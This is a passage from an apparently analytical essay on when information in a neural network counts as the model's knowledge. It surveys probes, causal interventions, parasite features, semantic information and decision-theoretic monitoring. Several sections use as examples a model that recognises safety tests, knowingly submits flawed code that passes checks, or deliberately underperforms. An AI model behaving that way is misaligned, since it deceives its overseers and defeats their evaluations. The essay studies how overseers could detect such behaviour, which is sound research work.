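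Limiting the decoder's running time doesn't solve this problem either. A program can decrypt the notes if it contains the decryption routine and the key, and the key adds only 256 bits to its length. The program saves about 1 bit per note, so with enough notes it is the best one. The notes then have almost no time-bounded entropy, although nobody without the key could find the program. In the theorem about pseudorandom strings, the seed is random, so a program can't contain it in advance. If we treat the key as random too, the notes look random to a fast observer. V-information has the same problem if the decoder family includes decryption with the right key.

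The architectural bottleneck principle works well if the decoder has the form of a single component that is too simple to decrypt a note. But if the decoder can have the form of all the remaining layers, researchers could choose decoder weights that contain the key. The principle would then give the same result for the model without the key as for the model with it, because the two models differ only in their weights.

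A knowledge extractor can't have the key built in. If it could get the answers from the keyless model, the two together would break the cipher quickly, which we assumed is impossible. With the keyholder, it only has to prompt the model to decrypt the note. Aaronson's comparison gives the same result as long as we let the decoder run the model further, because the keyholder then makes an otherwise impossible task easy.

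The extractor's weakness is that it gives the same result for the keyholder and the decrypter. That may be the right result if an overseer wants to know whether it is safe to give outsiders access to a model, because outsiders could prompt the keyholder too. If the overseer wants to know whether the model has already decrypted a particular note, a small probe is more informative, because it distinguishes the two. Even for the decrypter, the probe shows only that the answer lies along a direction in the activations, and the later layers might not use it.

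## Whether the model itself uses the information

Suppose a model decrypts a note by its tenth layer and stores the answer along one direction, but the weights after that layer multiply the direction by zero. A probe on the tenth layer could still read the answer perfectly, but the answer would have no effect on what the model writes, even if someone altered it along that direction.

On the view that knowledge requires use, information counts as the model's knowledge only if later parts of the model read it and it affects the output. By that standard, this model doesn't know what is in the note. Dretske similarly counts a belief as knowledge only if the information causes or sustains it. The view also fits what overseers care about, because a signal that a prompt is a test can't make the model behave better during tests if it never affects the output.

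To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers change a representation while the model runs and check whether the output changes as they predicted. This is called an intervention.

### Properties that a task never needed

Early evidence that probes find unused information came from small networks trained for one task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy used natural language inference, in which a network decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They looked at three properties: the tense of the verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether the object is singular or plural. For each property, they trained some networks on examples where it couldn't help with the answer and others on ordinary examples. Probes found the property about equally well in both kinds, even when the networks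 learned their word vectors from scratch.

They then built an artificial task in which they controlled exactly how a property related to the right answer. The property was whether the text contained a certain character. In one version it was random noise, and in another it correlated with something else in the data but not with the answer. In two more versions it explained the answer partly or completely. Probes found the property well above chance even when it was noise.

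This is less surprising given the theorem that transformers almost never give two different prompts the same representation. Training rewards a network for correct answers, which it can give without erasing information it doesn't need. The experiments also show that irrelevant information can remain readable to an ordinary probe, so limiting the decoder doesn't ensure that the model uses what the decoder finds.

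Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested use more directly in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed a property from BERT's representations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. To remove part of speech, for example, they trained a linear classifier to predict it. If the classifier reads a direction w of length 1, they replaced each representation h with

h − (w · h)w

which sets its component along w to zero. They then trained a new classifier on what was left and repeated the process until linear classifiers could no longer find the property. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

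Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property from BERT and how much removing that property harmed BERT's word predictions. They could therefore infer little from a high probe score about how much BERT relied on the property.

The directions removed to erase part of speech may also carry other properties that BERT needs, and a control that removes random directions doesn't rule that out. Removal may also leave a non-linear trace of the property. If removal harms the model's performance, that shows the directions matter, but not that the model uses them in the way we think. Swapping a property between two inputs is a more specific test, because we then have to predict which new answer the model will give.

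### Swapping a feature between two sentences

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana". One hypothesis is that a model produces this answer in two steps. It first computes whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the name in the other position.

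We can test this with a second sentence, in which Tom and Anna find a coin and Tom, who is named first, gives it to Anna. The sentence about Juana and Kristi is the base and the one about Tom and Anna is the source. We copy only the feature "the giver came first" from the source into the base. If the model follows the algorithm, it should then output "Kristi". This prediction is demanding because "Kristi" is the wrong answer for the base and doesn't appear in the source. Copying the source's whole representation should produce "Anna" instead.

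Researchers call this an interchange intervention. They don't know in advance which activations hold the feature, so they need an alignment map φ, an invertible function that translates activations into new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to the feature. Then they do the following:

1. Run the network on both sentences and record the two representations, h_base and h_source, at a chosen layer.
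2. Compute φ(h_base) and φ(h_source).
3. In φ(h_base), replace the feature's coordinates with those from φ(h_source).
4. Apply the inverse of φ to get a vector of activations, and run the remaining layers on it.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the network, after the intervention, gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If it does so for every pair, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning the network responds to these interventions as the algorithm would. Many researchers would then say that the network implements the algorithm.

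Researchers usually find φ by training it. In distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and colleagues, researchers freeze the network's weights and adjust φ until the output after a swap matches the algorithm's prediction. This tests whether the model uses the information better than a probe does, because the altered activations pass through the model's own later layers. But training φ also means searching for a map that makes the hypothesis come out true, so the result depends heavily on which maps researchers allow.

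### Any algorithm fits any network

Most researchers allow only linear maps, often only rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit, but Sutter and colleagues prove that the test is trivial without it. Under five assumptions, and for swaps between real inputs, any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

The sentences about names illustrate the idea of the proof. There are only countably many sentences, so the network produces only countably many representations. If no two sentences share a representation, the map can give each representation coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify the sentence. We assign one of these coordinates to the feature. After a swap, that coordinate identifies the source sentence and the others identify the base sentence.

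No single sentence produces this combination, so we can still choose which activations the inverse map turns it into. The two serial numbers identify both sentences, so we can work out that the algorithm would output "Kristi". We then pick a vector of activations that makes the network's remaining layers output "Kristi", and define the inverse map to turn the combination into that vector. There are uncountably many such vectors and only countably many combinations, so each combination can have its own vector and the map stays invertible.

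The proof assumes that inputs are countable and that every layer is injective, which together ensure that each input produces its own distinct activations at every layer. It also assumes that, for each possible answer, every layer has some setting of its activations that leads to that answer. This can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it mostly holds in practice. The network must be large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron, in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer. Finally, the network must already solve the task, so that it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

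The map in this proof looks up the two sentences, runs the algorithm and finds activations that produce the result. The network only has to be able to output each name. Similarly, a waterfall could be said to play chess if the translation from its states to chess moves computed the moves.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it by training, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. They used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to complete the sentences about names. Yet with a non-linear map, the interchange interventions were 100% accurate on randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they can't do the task. They can still pass the test because it scores the output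 after a swap, when the map has already set the activations.

The researchers also tracked the model with 410 million parameters through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers scored close to 100% both before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. A linear map came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

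So the map needed to make the algorithm fit became simpler as the model learned the task. This suggests a graded measure of use, in which a simpler map is stronger evidence. Voita and Titov similarly found that probes need a shorter description to read a property from a trained network than from a random one. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify trusting the linear result over the others. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

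A further experiment gives better grounds for preferring simple maps, because the researchers knew the right answer. They gave small networks three comparisons, P, Q and R, each of which is true if two vectors are equal. The task was to compute

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

which always has the same value as

Q and (P or R)

An algorithm for the first formula would compute "P and Q" and "Q and R" as intermediate steps. An algorithm for the second would compute Q and "P or R". The researchers trained one network to store the first algorithm's intermediate steps in its second layer. With a linear map, the first algorithm scored 100% on this network and the second scored about 75%. On a network trained to store the second algorithm's steps, the second scored 100% and the first about 65%. With a non-linear map, the differences almost disappeared for both networks.

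Linear maps therefore identified the right algorithm when non-linear ones couldn't. But the test favoured linear maps, because the training placed each intermediate step in its own set of neurons, where even a map that leaves the activations unchanged could find it. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A linear map can miss a feature stored in such a shape, even if the model uses it.

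Testing on new inputs helps, and it doesn't require ruling out non-linear maps. In the main experiment with names, no sentence appeared in both training and test data, but the same names did. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, a non-linear map still scored 100% and a linear one did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned something about particular names, whereas the trained model contained something more general that the map could use.

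A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful transfer. The researchers repeated the original experiment on five more Pythia models with different random starting weights. One had learned the task, but the researchers couldn't find a non-linear map that worked on it, and they suspect they didn't train the map well enough. An overseer could therefore be wrong to conclude from this failure that the model didn't use the feature.

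### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't solve the problem. A linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, which makes the model appear to use a feature that it doesn't. They call the result a parasite feature.

Their first example is a thought experiment. An ordinary English model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". A second model is identical except for an added neuron whose activation is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the rest of the model can't use its activation, and the second model behaves exactly like the first on every input.

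An absurd hypothesis is that the model chooses a singular verb after "The man" and a plural one after "The woman". In this example, two numbers describe each sentence, the gender neuron's activation and the position along the direction that controls the verb. The model outputs "are" if the second number is positive and "is" if it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so "The man" might be at (−1, −0.5) and "The woman" at (1, −0.5).

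Suppose the alignment map assigns the supposed feature to a line at 45 degrees between the two directions. To copy the feature from "The woman" into "The man", we take the difference between the sentences, (2, 0), and keep only the part along this line, (1, 1). Adding that to "The man" gives (0, 0.5), and the model now outputs "are". The hypothesis passes the test, although the gender neuron can't affect anything and the model would never continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are" without this intervention.

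The numbers had to be right for this to work, because a rotation can't amplify the difference. A general linear map can. A swap of one coordinate has the form

h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction that the map reads and w is the direction in which it moves the activations. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. With a general linear map they can differ, provided that r · w = 1. In the example, the map could read only gender, with r = (1, 0), and use w = (1, λ). The verb coordinate then moves by 2λ, and the researcher can choose λ.

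Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that this works under fairly mild conditions. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular. Along the direction that separates the two groups of inputs, suppose the groups' representations lie on opposite sides of zero, all more than d away from it, and let s be the largest difference between two members of the same group. Along the direction that changes the output, let t be the distance from zero beyond which the output is reliably one thing or the other, g the smallest gap between any representation and that threshold, and m the largest distance of any representation from zero.

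A swap within a group moves the output coordinate by at most λs, which must be less than g if the output is to stay the same. A swap between groups moves it by more than 2dλ, which must be at least m + t to guarantee a change. A suitable λ exists whenever

(m + t)/(2d) < g/s

so the groups must be tight and well separated compared with the distances needed to change the output. The theorem doesn't require the model to connect the two directions in any way. A similar theorem covers rotations, but its conditions are stricter. One of them is that d must be greater than m + t.

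### Agreement and addition in real models

Even without deliberately added neurons, real models have directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task, as the experiments on language inference found. Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for the gender-to-verb feature in Pythia-1B. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the resulting coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, this combined map could, across much of the network, use the subject's gender to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

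They repeated the experiment on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, at the best layer, the swap made the verb form predicted by the absurd rule about 17 times more probable relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, the two kinds of map did about equally well, at roughly 12 and 13 times. The researchers leave the reason open, but plain rotations may find parasite features too.

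Nobody is likely to believe that English verbs agree with the subject's gender, so this feature would mislead few people. The second case is more worrying because the hypothesis is sensible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a natural guess is that it uses the method children learn: it adds the ones digits, works out whether to carry a one, and uses that to get the tens digit. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the guess is right, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 81.

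Rotations couldn't do this, but the slightly more flexible map could, with high accuracy on sums outside its training data. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then ran three checks at layer 20, where the map worked best. Without them, a researcher could easily have reported that Llama uses a carry feature and that rotations had been too restrictive to find it.

The researchers moved the model's activations to points across the plane formed by the map's two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other, and both kinds of sum lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. In a comparison with real subject–verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In that comparison, the same direction separated the inputs and changed the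 output, as we'd expect if the model used it.

They then removed the plane from the activations, and accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than for random planes, so Llama may use the plane a little but doesn't depend on it to add. This isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for removed parts.

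The third check seems the most persuasive. It tested whether the same kind of map could use the carry to change the answer by a number other than 10. The map could do so for every number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when there is a carry. Since the map works for 7 too, its success with 10 is no reason to think that the model carries. Llama might still represent the carry in some other way, perhaps non-linearly.

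### Which evidence of use holds up

A successful intervention is strong evidence that the model uses the information only if we can rule out that the map performs the computation itself or joins unrelated directions. Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs help rule out the first possibility but aren't enough to rule out the second. In another experiment with Llama, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used whether a review was about food or entertainment to control whether the model called it positive or negative. The map still made the target label about 37 times more probable relative to the other when they tested it on nouns and adjectives that hadn't appeared in its training. A parasite feature can transfer to new inputs even though the connection between its two directions is false, because the directions themselves are real and general.

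A researcher also has to check whether the two directions are independent, and independence has no agreed definition. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suggest two signs of it. One is that the properties are unrelated in the training data, like a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that moving along one direction doesn't shift the point at which the other changes the output. They regard either sign as generally sufficient but not necessary. Addition lacks the first sign because a carry affects the tens digit. The case against the carry feature therefore rests on the geometry, the removal and the control with other numbers.

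Researchers had already disagreed about which directions make an intervention misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) described a similar illusion, in which an intervention combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that a model's real representation of a feature may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that uses such directions isn't necessarily misleading. Parasite features avoid part of this dispute because they mislead by combining directions that the model doesn't use together, though it may use each one for something.

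The same mistake is possible with claims that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Suppose an overseer finds a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones, and pushing activations along it makes the model refuse harmful requests more often. The model might refuse more because it recognises tests, or because the direction happens to overlap with another that makes refusals more likely. A better experiment would be to remove the direction while the model reads real test prompts and check whether refusals fall. The overseer could also check whether an equally simple map can make the test signal control something irrelevant, such as the length of the answer. If it can, the original result is weak evidence that the model refuses more because it recognises tests.

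### Knowledge that lies unused

The main objection to requiring use is that people know many things they aren't using. Someone who knows the capital of Mongolia still knows it while washing the dishes. An intervention can only show whether a model uses information for particular inputs and outputs. The passages that Nikolaou and colleagues put before the sentence about a lazy dog didn't affect the next word, but a model could still use them to answer a later question.

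Information could instead count as knowledge if the model would use it in some circumstances. By this standard, the model knows the passage but not the information in the gender neuron, since no prompt could make a neuron without outgoing connections affect the output. But showing that a model doesn't know something would then be as hard as showing that unlearning succeeded, because someone would have to show that no prompt makes the model use the information.

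It also isn't obvious that only prompts should count. A developer could give the gender neuron an outgoing connection with a little further training, and the model would then use information that it had been computing all along. If the model will run with fixed weights, an overseer can reasonably ignore a signal that no prompt can bring into use. But if the developer plans to publish the weights, other people can train the model further, and they may want the information that it doesn't use today.

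## Whether knowledge depends on a goal

Information can change what a model writes without helping it to do anything. A quirk of training might make a model more formal whenever a prompt contains an odd number of commas. An intervention would show that the model uses this information, but it would be strange to call the quirk understanding. On a stricter view, information counts as knowledge only if it is useful for a goal. A map matters because it helps people reach their destination, and overseers worry about models that recognise tests because recognising a test could help a model to pass it.

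### Knowledge as what makes action effective

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tries defining knowledge as whatever brings about effective action towards a goal. One of his examples is a computer that searches the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. At first, the computer has a similar chance of success wherever the satellite is. As observations come in, it settles on one position. By the time it transmits, it will succeed if the satellite is there and fail if it is anywhere else. Gaining knowledge has made its success depend more on how the world is.

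Flint turns this into a test. A go-kart's computer uses a camera to plan each turn. Just as the kart enters a right turn, we freeze the world and swap in a left turn. The kart takes the left turn worse than it would have after a normal approach, because it has already partly committed to turning right. Let P(e) be the kart's performance when it starts in environment e, and P(e | e₀) its performance in e after a sudden move there from e₀. Its knowledge of e₀ is then the average, over environments e similar to e₀, of

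P(e) − P(e | e₀)

A simpler kart drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects itself and carries on. It behaves the same with or without the swap, so it scores zero. It still scores zero if we add a recorder that saves data from many sensors to a hard drive, even though the kart may then share more information with the course than the kart that plans ahead. Flint's test puts these cases in the right order, which mutual information couldn't do.

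A researcher could run a similar test on a language model. A transformer keeps activations for text it has already read, so the researcher could have it read the opening of a safety test, then give it an ordinary request and see whether it does worse than it would without the opening. But this kind of test counts any commitment that lowers performance, whether or not it comes from knowledge. For example, a go-kart that arrives on a dry course with wet tyres will do worse than one that started there, even though the water on its tyres isn't knowledge of the weather.

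Flint rejects the definition for a different reason. Suppose a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, and the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. The map improved nobody's performance, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated on board, although a visitor could have watched it accumulate. The case matters to him because he would worry about what his robot vacuum cleaner understood even if it never acted on that understanding.

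One reader pointed out that this argument also applies to the data recorder, since we could retrieve accurate data from it. The reader suggested that the map and the recorder differ in how much computation somebody needs before the contents can guide a decision. A map shows the coast directly, while the shape of the course has to be computed from the recorder's sensor data. V-information measures something close to this difference, which doesn't depend on anyone using either object.

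Another reader proposed making the definition relative to an agent. On this proposal, knowledge about X accumulates in a region R, accessibly for an agent A, to the extent that A can base its behaviour on X by observing R instead of X. In the ship example, X is the coastline, R is the map and A is a helmsman trying to reach a village. The helmsman makes use of the knowledge in the map if four conditions hold:

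1. Changing the map would change how he steers.
2. He can reach the village from a wider range of situations than he could if he ignored the map.
3. Seeing the coastline as well would not widen that range much.
4. If he had no map, seeing the coastline would widen it a lot.

The last two conditions establish that the map helps because it stands in for the coastline, rather than for some unrelated reason. An unread map can still contain accessible knowledge if a small change, such as moving it onto another ship, would lead a helmsman to use it. But, as the reader noticed, a helmsman on the other side of the world has no use for this map, and would use it only if we changed his goal by giving him a new destination. So the definition covers unused knowledge only when a suitable goal already exists.

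If we apply the proposal to a neural network, R is the activations at some layer, but A could be the network's later layers or the overseer who reads the activations. The same activations could contain knowledge that is accessible to one but not the other.

### Scrambling the link between a system and its surroundings

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use a goal that belongs to the system itself, its continued existence. They define semantic, or meaningful, information as the part of the information a system shares with its environment that the system needs in order to persist.

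Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition starts with a joint distribution p(x₀, y₀) over the initial states of the system and its environment. Both then change over time until a chosen moment τ, when a viability function measures how well the system has maintained its existence. For this function, they mostly use the negative of the entropy of the system's state. An organism can stay alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its matter, so it is probably dead if its state is very unpredictable.

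Next, they scramble the initial correlations by replacing p(x₀, y₀) with p(x₀)p(y₀). Each system still starts in a typical state and each environment is still typical, but the two no longer match. The value of the information is

viability with the correlations − viability after scrambling

If we move each rock to a random field, the rocks are about as intact a year later as they would have been anyway. Hurricanes moved to other warm seas are also in much the same state an hour later. But if we move birds that have hidden food for the winter to an unfamiliar forest, they can't find the food, and more of them die. The information in a bird's memory is therefore valuable in this sense, while a rock's correlations with its field are not. This deals with one of the examples that led Flint to reject mutual information.

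Complete scrambling shows that some of the information matters, but not how much of it. Suppose an animal has 1 bit of information about which of two places has food, and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its survival. To isolate the useful bit, Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider partial scrambling. They sort the possible states of the environment into groups and leave the system with information only about which group the actual state is in. The amount of semantic information is the smallest mutual information left by any grouping that doesn't change viability.

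They work this out for an agent in a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent starts in the middle with exact information about where it is, which is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. It moves towards the food and eats as soon as it is within one step. If the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it loses nothing if we merge those three. Merging any others would make it miss some meals. The remaining groups have probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and their entropy is

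2 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 1.37 bits

So about 60% of the agent's information is meaningful. Simulations in *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) show the same pattern for a forager that senses its surroundings as it moves. Removing some of the correlations between the forager and its environment did not reduce its ability to survive, as long as the amount left stayed above a threshold.

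The value of information can also be negative. In another version of the five-location model, the agent moves away from the food, so it would do better if we scrambled its stored information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat such cases as a form of misrepresentation. The bits still count as semantic information because they affect the agent's chance of survival, even though they lower it.

### What would count as persistence for a trained model

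Taken literally, this definition classes a language model with rocks, because a file of weights on a disk survives equally well whether or not the activations match the prompt. Low entropy is no better than survival as a goal, because a network that gave every prompt the same answer would have the lowest possible output entropy.

So we need a replacement for persistence. There is a precedent in research on synthetic cells, artificial compartments that imitate some functions of living cells but are not alive. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* suggests judging them by whether they complete a predefined task, such as responding to chemical signals by producing a toxin that kills cancer cells. Researchers can then scramble the signals and measure how much worse the cells do.

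For a language model, one candidate measure of viability is the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Researchers would scramble the link between the activations and the prompt, and count the bits whose removal makes predictions worse. By this standard, nearly any information in the activations that helps predict what comes next counts as knowledge, including that a prompt is a test, if tests tend to continue differently from other text. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition counts all the information needed to keep viability exactly the same, so a detail that improves the average loss by a billionth counts just as grammar does. Because measurements have sampling error, researchers would have to ignore small changes, and could then miss a dangerous fact about a pathogen that affects one prediction in a billion.

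Another candidate for the goal is the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of automatic checks and 0 if it doesn't. Information about which cases the checks cover is then valuable, but information that the program fails in a case they don't cover has no value, because the reward is the same either way. By this measure, the model would not count as knowing about that flaw even if it wrote a comment warning of it, so an overseer who wants to know whether the model knowingly delivered broken code would get the wrong answer.

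The closest match to persistence is probably whether the developer keeps the model in service. If developers release models that pass safety tests and retrain those that fail, information about which prompts are tests could strongly affect whether a model continues in its present form. That information would count as semantic even if the model had no preference about its future, just as a bacterium's information about where food is counts whether or not the bacterium wants to live.

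Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist chooses the viability function. They still prefer it to an ordinary goal because it is defined for every physical system and because achieving almost any other goal requires continuing to exist. Neither reason applies to training loss or reward, so replacing the viability function with either one loses much of the original appeal.

Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, proposes dropping viability altogether, partly because systems such as neural networks may have no natural connection to survival. He scrambles some bits, lets the system run, and compares the distribution of its final states, p̂, with the distribution p that it would have reached otherwise:

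[½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(p̂ ‖ m)] / number of bits scrambled

where m is the average of p and p̂, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If scrambling one bit lowers the probability that a model refuses a request from 0.9 to 0.5, the score is about 0.15. This requires no goal, but a pointless effect scores as highly as a useful one of the same size, so we are back to counting whatever the model uses, including the number of commas.

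### Replacing log loss with any utility

In a comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, the user johnswentworth describes how economists can treat information as a constraint on action. A medieval smith might want to treat iron differently depending on its composition, but if he can't tell two kinds apart, he has to treat them the same way. A note with a different symbol for each kind removes the constraint, and its value is how much better he can then do.

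Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, combine this idea with limits on the decoder. Where V-information scores decoders by log loss, their generalised version lets a decoder d in the family V output anything, such as a probability, an answer or a decision. A utility function u(t, output) gives the value of that output when the true value of the property T is t. If C is what the decoder already has, the best expected utility without and with the representation R is

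U(T | C) = sup over d in V of E[u(T, d[C])]

U(T | C, R) = sup over d in V of E[u(T, d[C, R])]

where "sup" is the counterpart of "inf" for the highest value. Generalised V-information is the gain:

U(T | C, R) − U(T | C)

If the outputs are probabilities and the utility is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true value, this is ordinary V-information. With other utilities, a signal that carries more bits can yield less utility.

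Suppose a model's programs are flawed with probability 0.05. Releasing a flawed program costs 10, blocking a sound one costs 1, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. Without a signal, releasing everything costs 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 per program on average, and blocking everything costs 0.95, so the overseer should release. If a signal changes the probability of a flaw to p, blocking becomes better only when

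10p > 1 − p

which means that p has to exceed 1/11, or about 0.091.

Signal A moves the probability to 0.08 for half the programs and to 0.02 for the other half. It provides about 0.015 bits, but 0.08 is still too low to justify blocking. The overseer still releases every program, so the signal has no value for this decision.

Signal B moves the probability to 0.2 for one program in twenty and to about 0.042 for the rest. It provides only about 0.011 bits, but the overseer should now block the suspicious programs, at an average cost of 0.8 each. Releasing the others costs about 0.42 each, so the expected cost is

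0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.42 ≈ 0.44

The signal therefore saves 0.06 per program.

The result reverses if releasing a flawed program carries a loss of 30. Blocking is then better whenever p exceeds 1/31, or about 0.032, so without a signal the overseer should block everything, for an expected loss of 0.95. Signal B never brings p below 0.032, so the overseer should still block everything. Signal A lets the overseer release half the programs, which lowers the expected loss to 0.76.

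| Utility | Gain from signal A | Gain from signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the truth | 0.015 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Share of correct yes/no guesses | 0 | 0 |
| Releasing a flawed program costs 10 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Releasing a flawed program costs 30 | 0.19 | 0 |

Neither signal improves the accuracy of yes/no guesses, because the best guess is always that the program is sound. A researcher who reported only accuracy would discard both signals.

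*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (2017) explains that one signal is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when the second could be produced by garbling the first, which means adding noise to its output or merging some of its values. Garbling can only average the probabilities that a signal leads to, so it can't produce one outside their original range. Signal B can't be a garbled A because it leads to a probability of 0.2, which is above A's range, and A can't be a garbled B because it leads to 0.02, which is below B's. Each signal must therefore be better for some decision, so more mutual information doesn't guarantee more usefulness, even to an overseer who makes perfect use of either signal.

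These gains describe what the best decoder could do with the signal. They can't be negative if the family includes decoders that ignore the signal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's value depends on what the system actually does, so it can be negative. A signal can therefore be very valuable to an overseer even when the model doesn't use it or uses it badly.

### Whose goal counts

The overseer's costs seem to be the wrong basis for deciding what the model knows, although they are the right costs for deciding whether to build a monitor. If usefulness to the overseer determined whether information was the model's knowledge, raising the cost of releasing flawed code from 10 to 30 would make signal A knowledge and stop signal B from being knowledge, without any change to the model.

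Some philosophers think that knowledge depends on practical interests. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, argues that a person can lose knowledge when the odds are long, that is, when they would risk a lot for a small gain, and that this often happens when they could easily check before acting. A programmer might know that her code is sound in a casual conversation, but not when she could run a quick test before installing it in a hospital. But the interests in such cases belong to the person who has or lacks the knowledge, so the cases give no reason to make a model's knowledge depend on someone else's interests.

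Using the model's own goals would avoid this problem if we could find out what they are. Planning works out how to act from a goal and a model of the world, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour and a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) adds a third inference, from behaviour and goals to a model of the world. Each requires two of the three, so an overseer who has only the behaviour can't use any of them. A model that submits a flawed program may have been trying to write a sound one and missed the flaw, or it may have noticed the flaw and been trying only to pass the checks. If we have to know whether it noticed the flaw to identify its goal, we can't use the goal to find out whether it noticed.

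Where the goals are known, though, the paper strongly supports linking knowledge to effective action. It proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof shows how to reconstruct that model from the agent's choices. Similarly, we can find out how biased someone thinks a coin is by offering them bets. If they would rather bet on "more than six heads in ten throws" than on "six or fewer", but prefer "seven or fewer" to "more than seven", we can estimate the probability they give to heads.

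The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption and shows that the result also holds for less general agents, because the proof needs only goals made up of two alternatives or parts. Neither result lets us infer ignorance from failure. An agent might have an accurate world model and still do badly, for instance because it isn't pursuing the goal we gave it. This limits how useful the results are for a trained model that might deliberately underperform.

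Considering many goals also helps account for idle knowledge. The sunken map would have helped anyone who wanted to sail along that coast, and a language model can take on a new goal whenever someone writes a new prompt. We could therefore say information is knowledge if it would help with any of a wide range of goals, including goals nobody has set yet.

But the range can't include every goal. One possible goal is to predict a property with the lowest possible log loss. If we allow that goal for every property, and allow decoders of unlimited power, then every correlation is useful for something and the gain is just mutual information. The metal case with its traces of light would then count as knowing where the object is after all. Someone who holds that knowledge depends on a goal therefore has to name the goals as well as the decoders. For dangerous information that a developer has tried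 to remove, the goals should include those of people who might misuse the model, even if the model was never trained to pursue them.

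## Whether the information is about the truth or about something correlated with it

Suppose a direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones, a simple probe can read it, and the model uses it to do its task well. The direction might still represent what most people believe, or what tends to appear in encyclopedias. Both usually agree with the truth, so both carry information about it. To tell when a model is asserting something it takes to be false, an overseer needs to know whether the direction represents the truth or one of these correlates, and measuring information doesn't seem to be enough to determine that.

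### States that can never be wrong

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and that information can't be false. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is always true, from representation, which can be false. A map that puts a town on the wrong side of a river still represents the town. A theory of representation therefore has to allow for error, which is difficult for a theory based only on information.

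Suppose a neuron is active on every safety test, and also whenever a student pastes in an exam question. We'd like to say that it misrepresents the student's prompt as a test, but we can't if a state means whatever it carries information about, in Dretske's strict sense. In that sense, a state carries information about something only if it makes that thing certain. The neuron's activity makes it certain only that the prompt is a test or an exam question, so that is what it means, and this is true of the student's prompt. We can explain away any other apparent error by widening the meaning again, so the neuron never misrepresents anything.

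Shannon's mutual information can't show which property the neuron represents. The neuron shares some bits with whether the prompt is a test, whether it is a test or an exam question, and whether it contains a question mark. If we chose the property with the highest mutual information, we would again get "test or exam question", which the neuron tracks perfectly.

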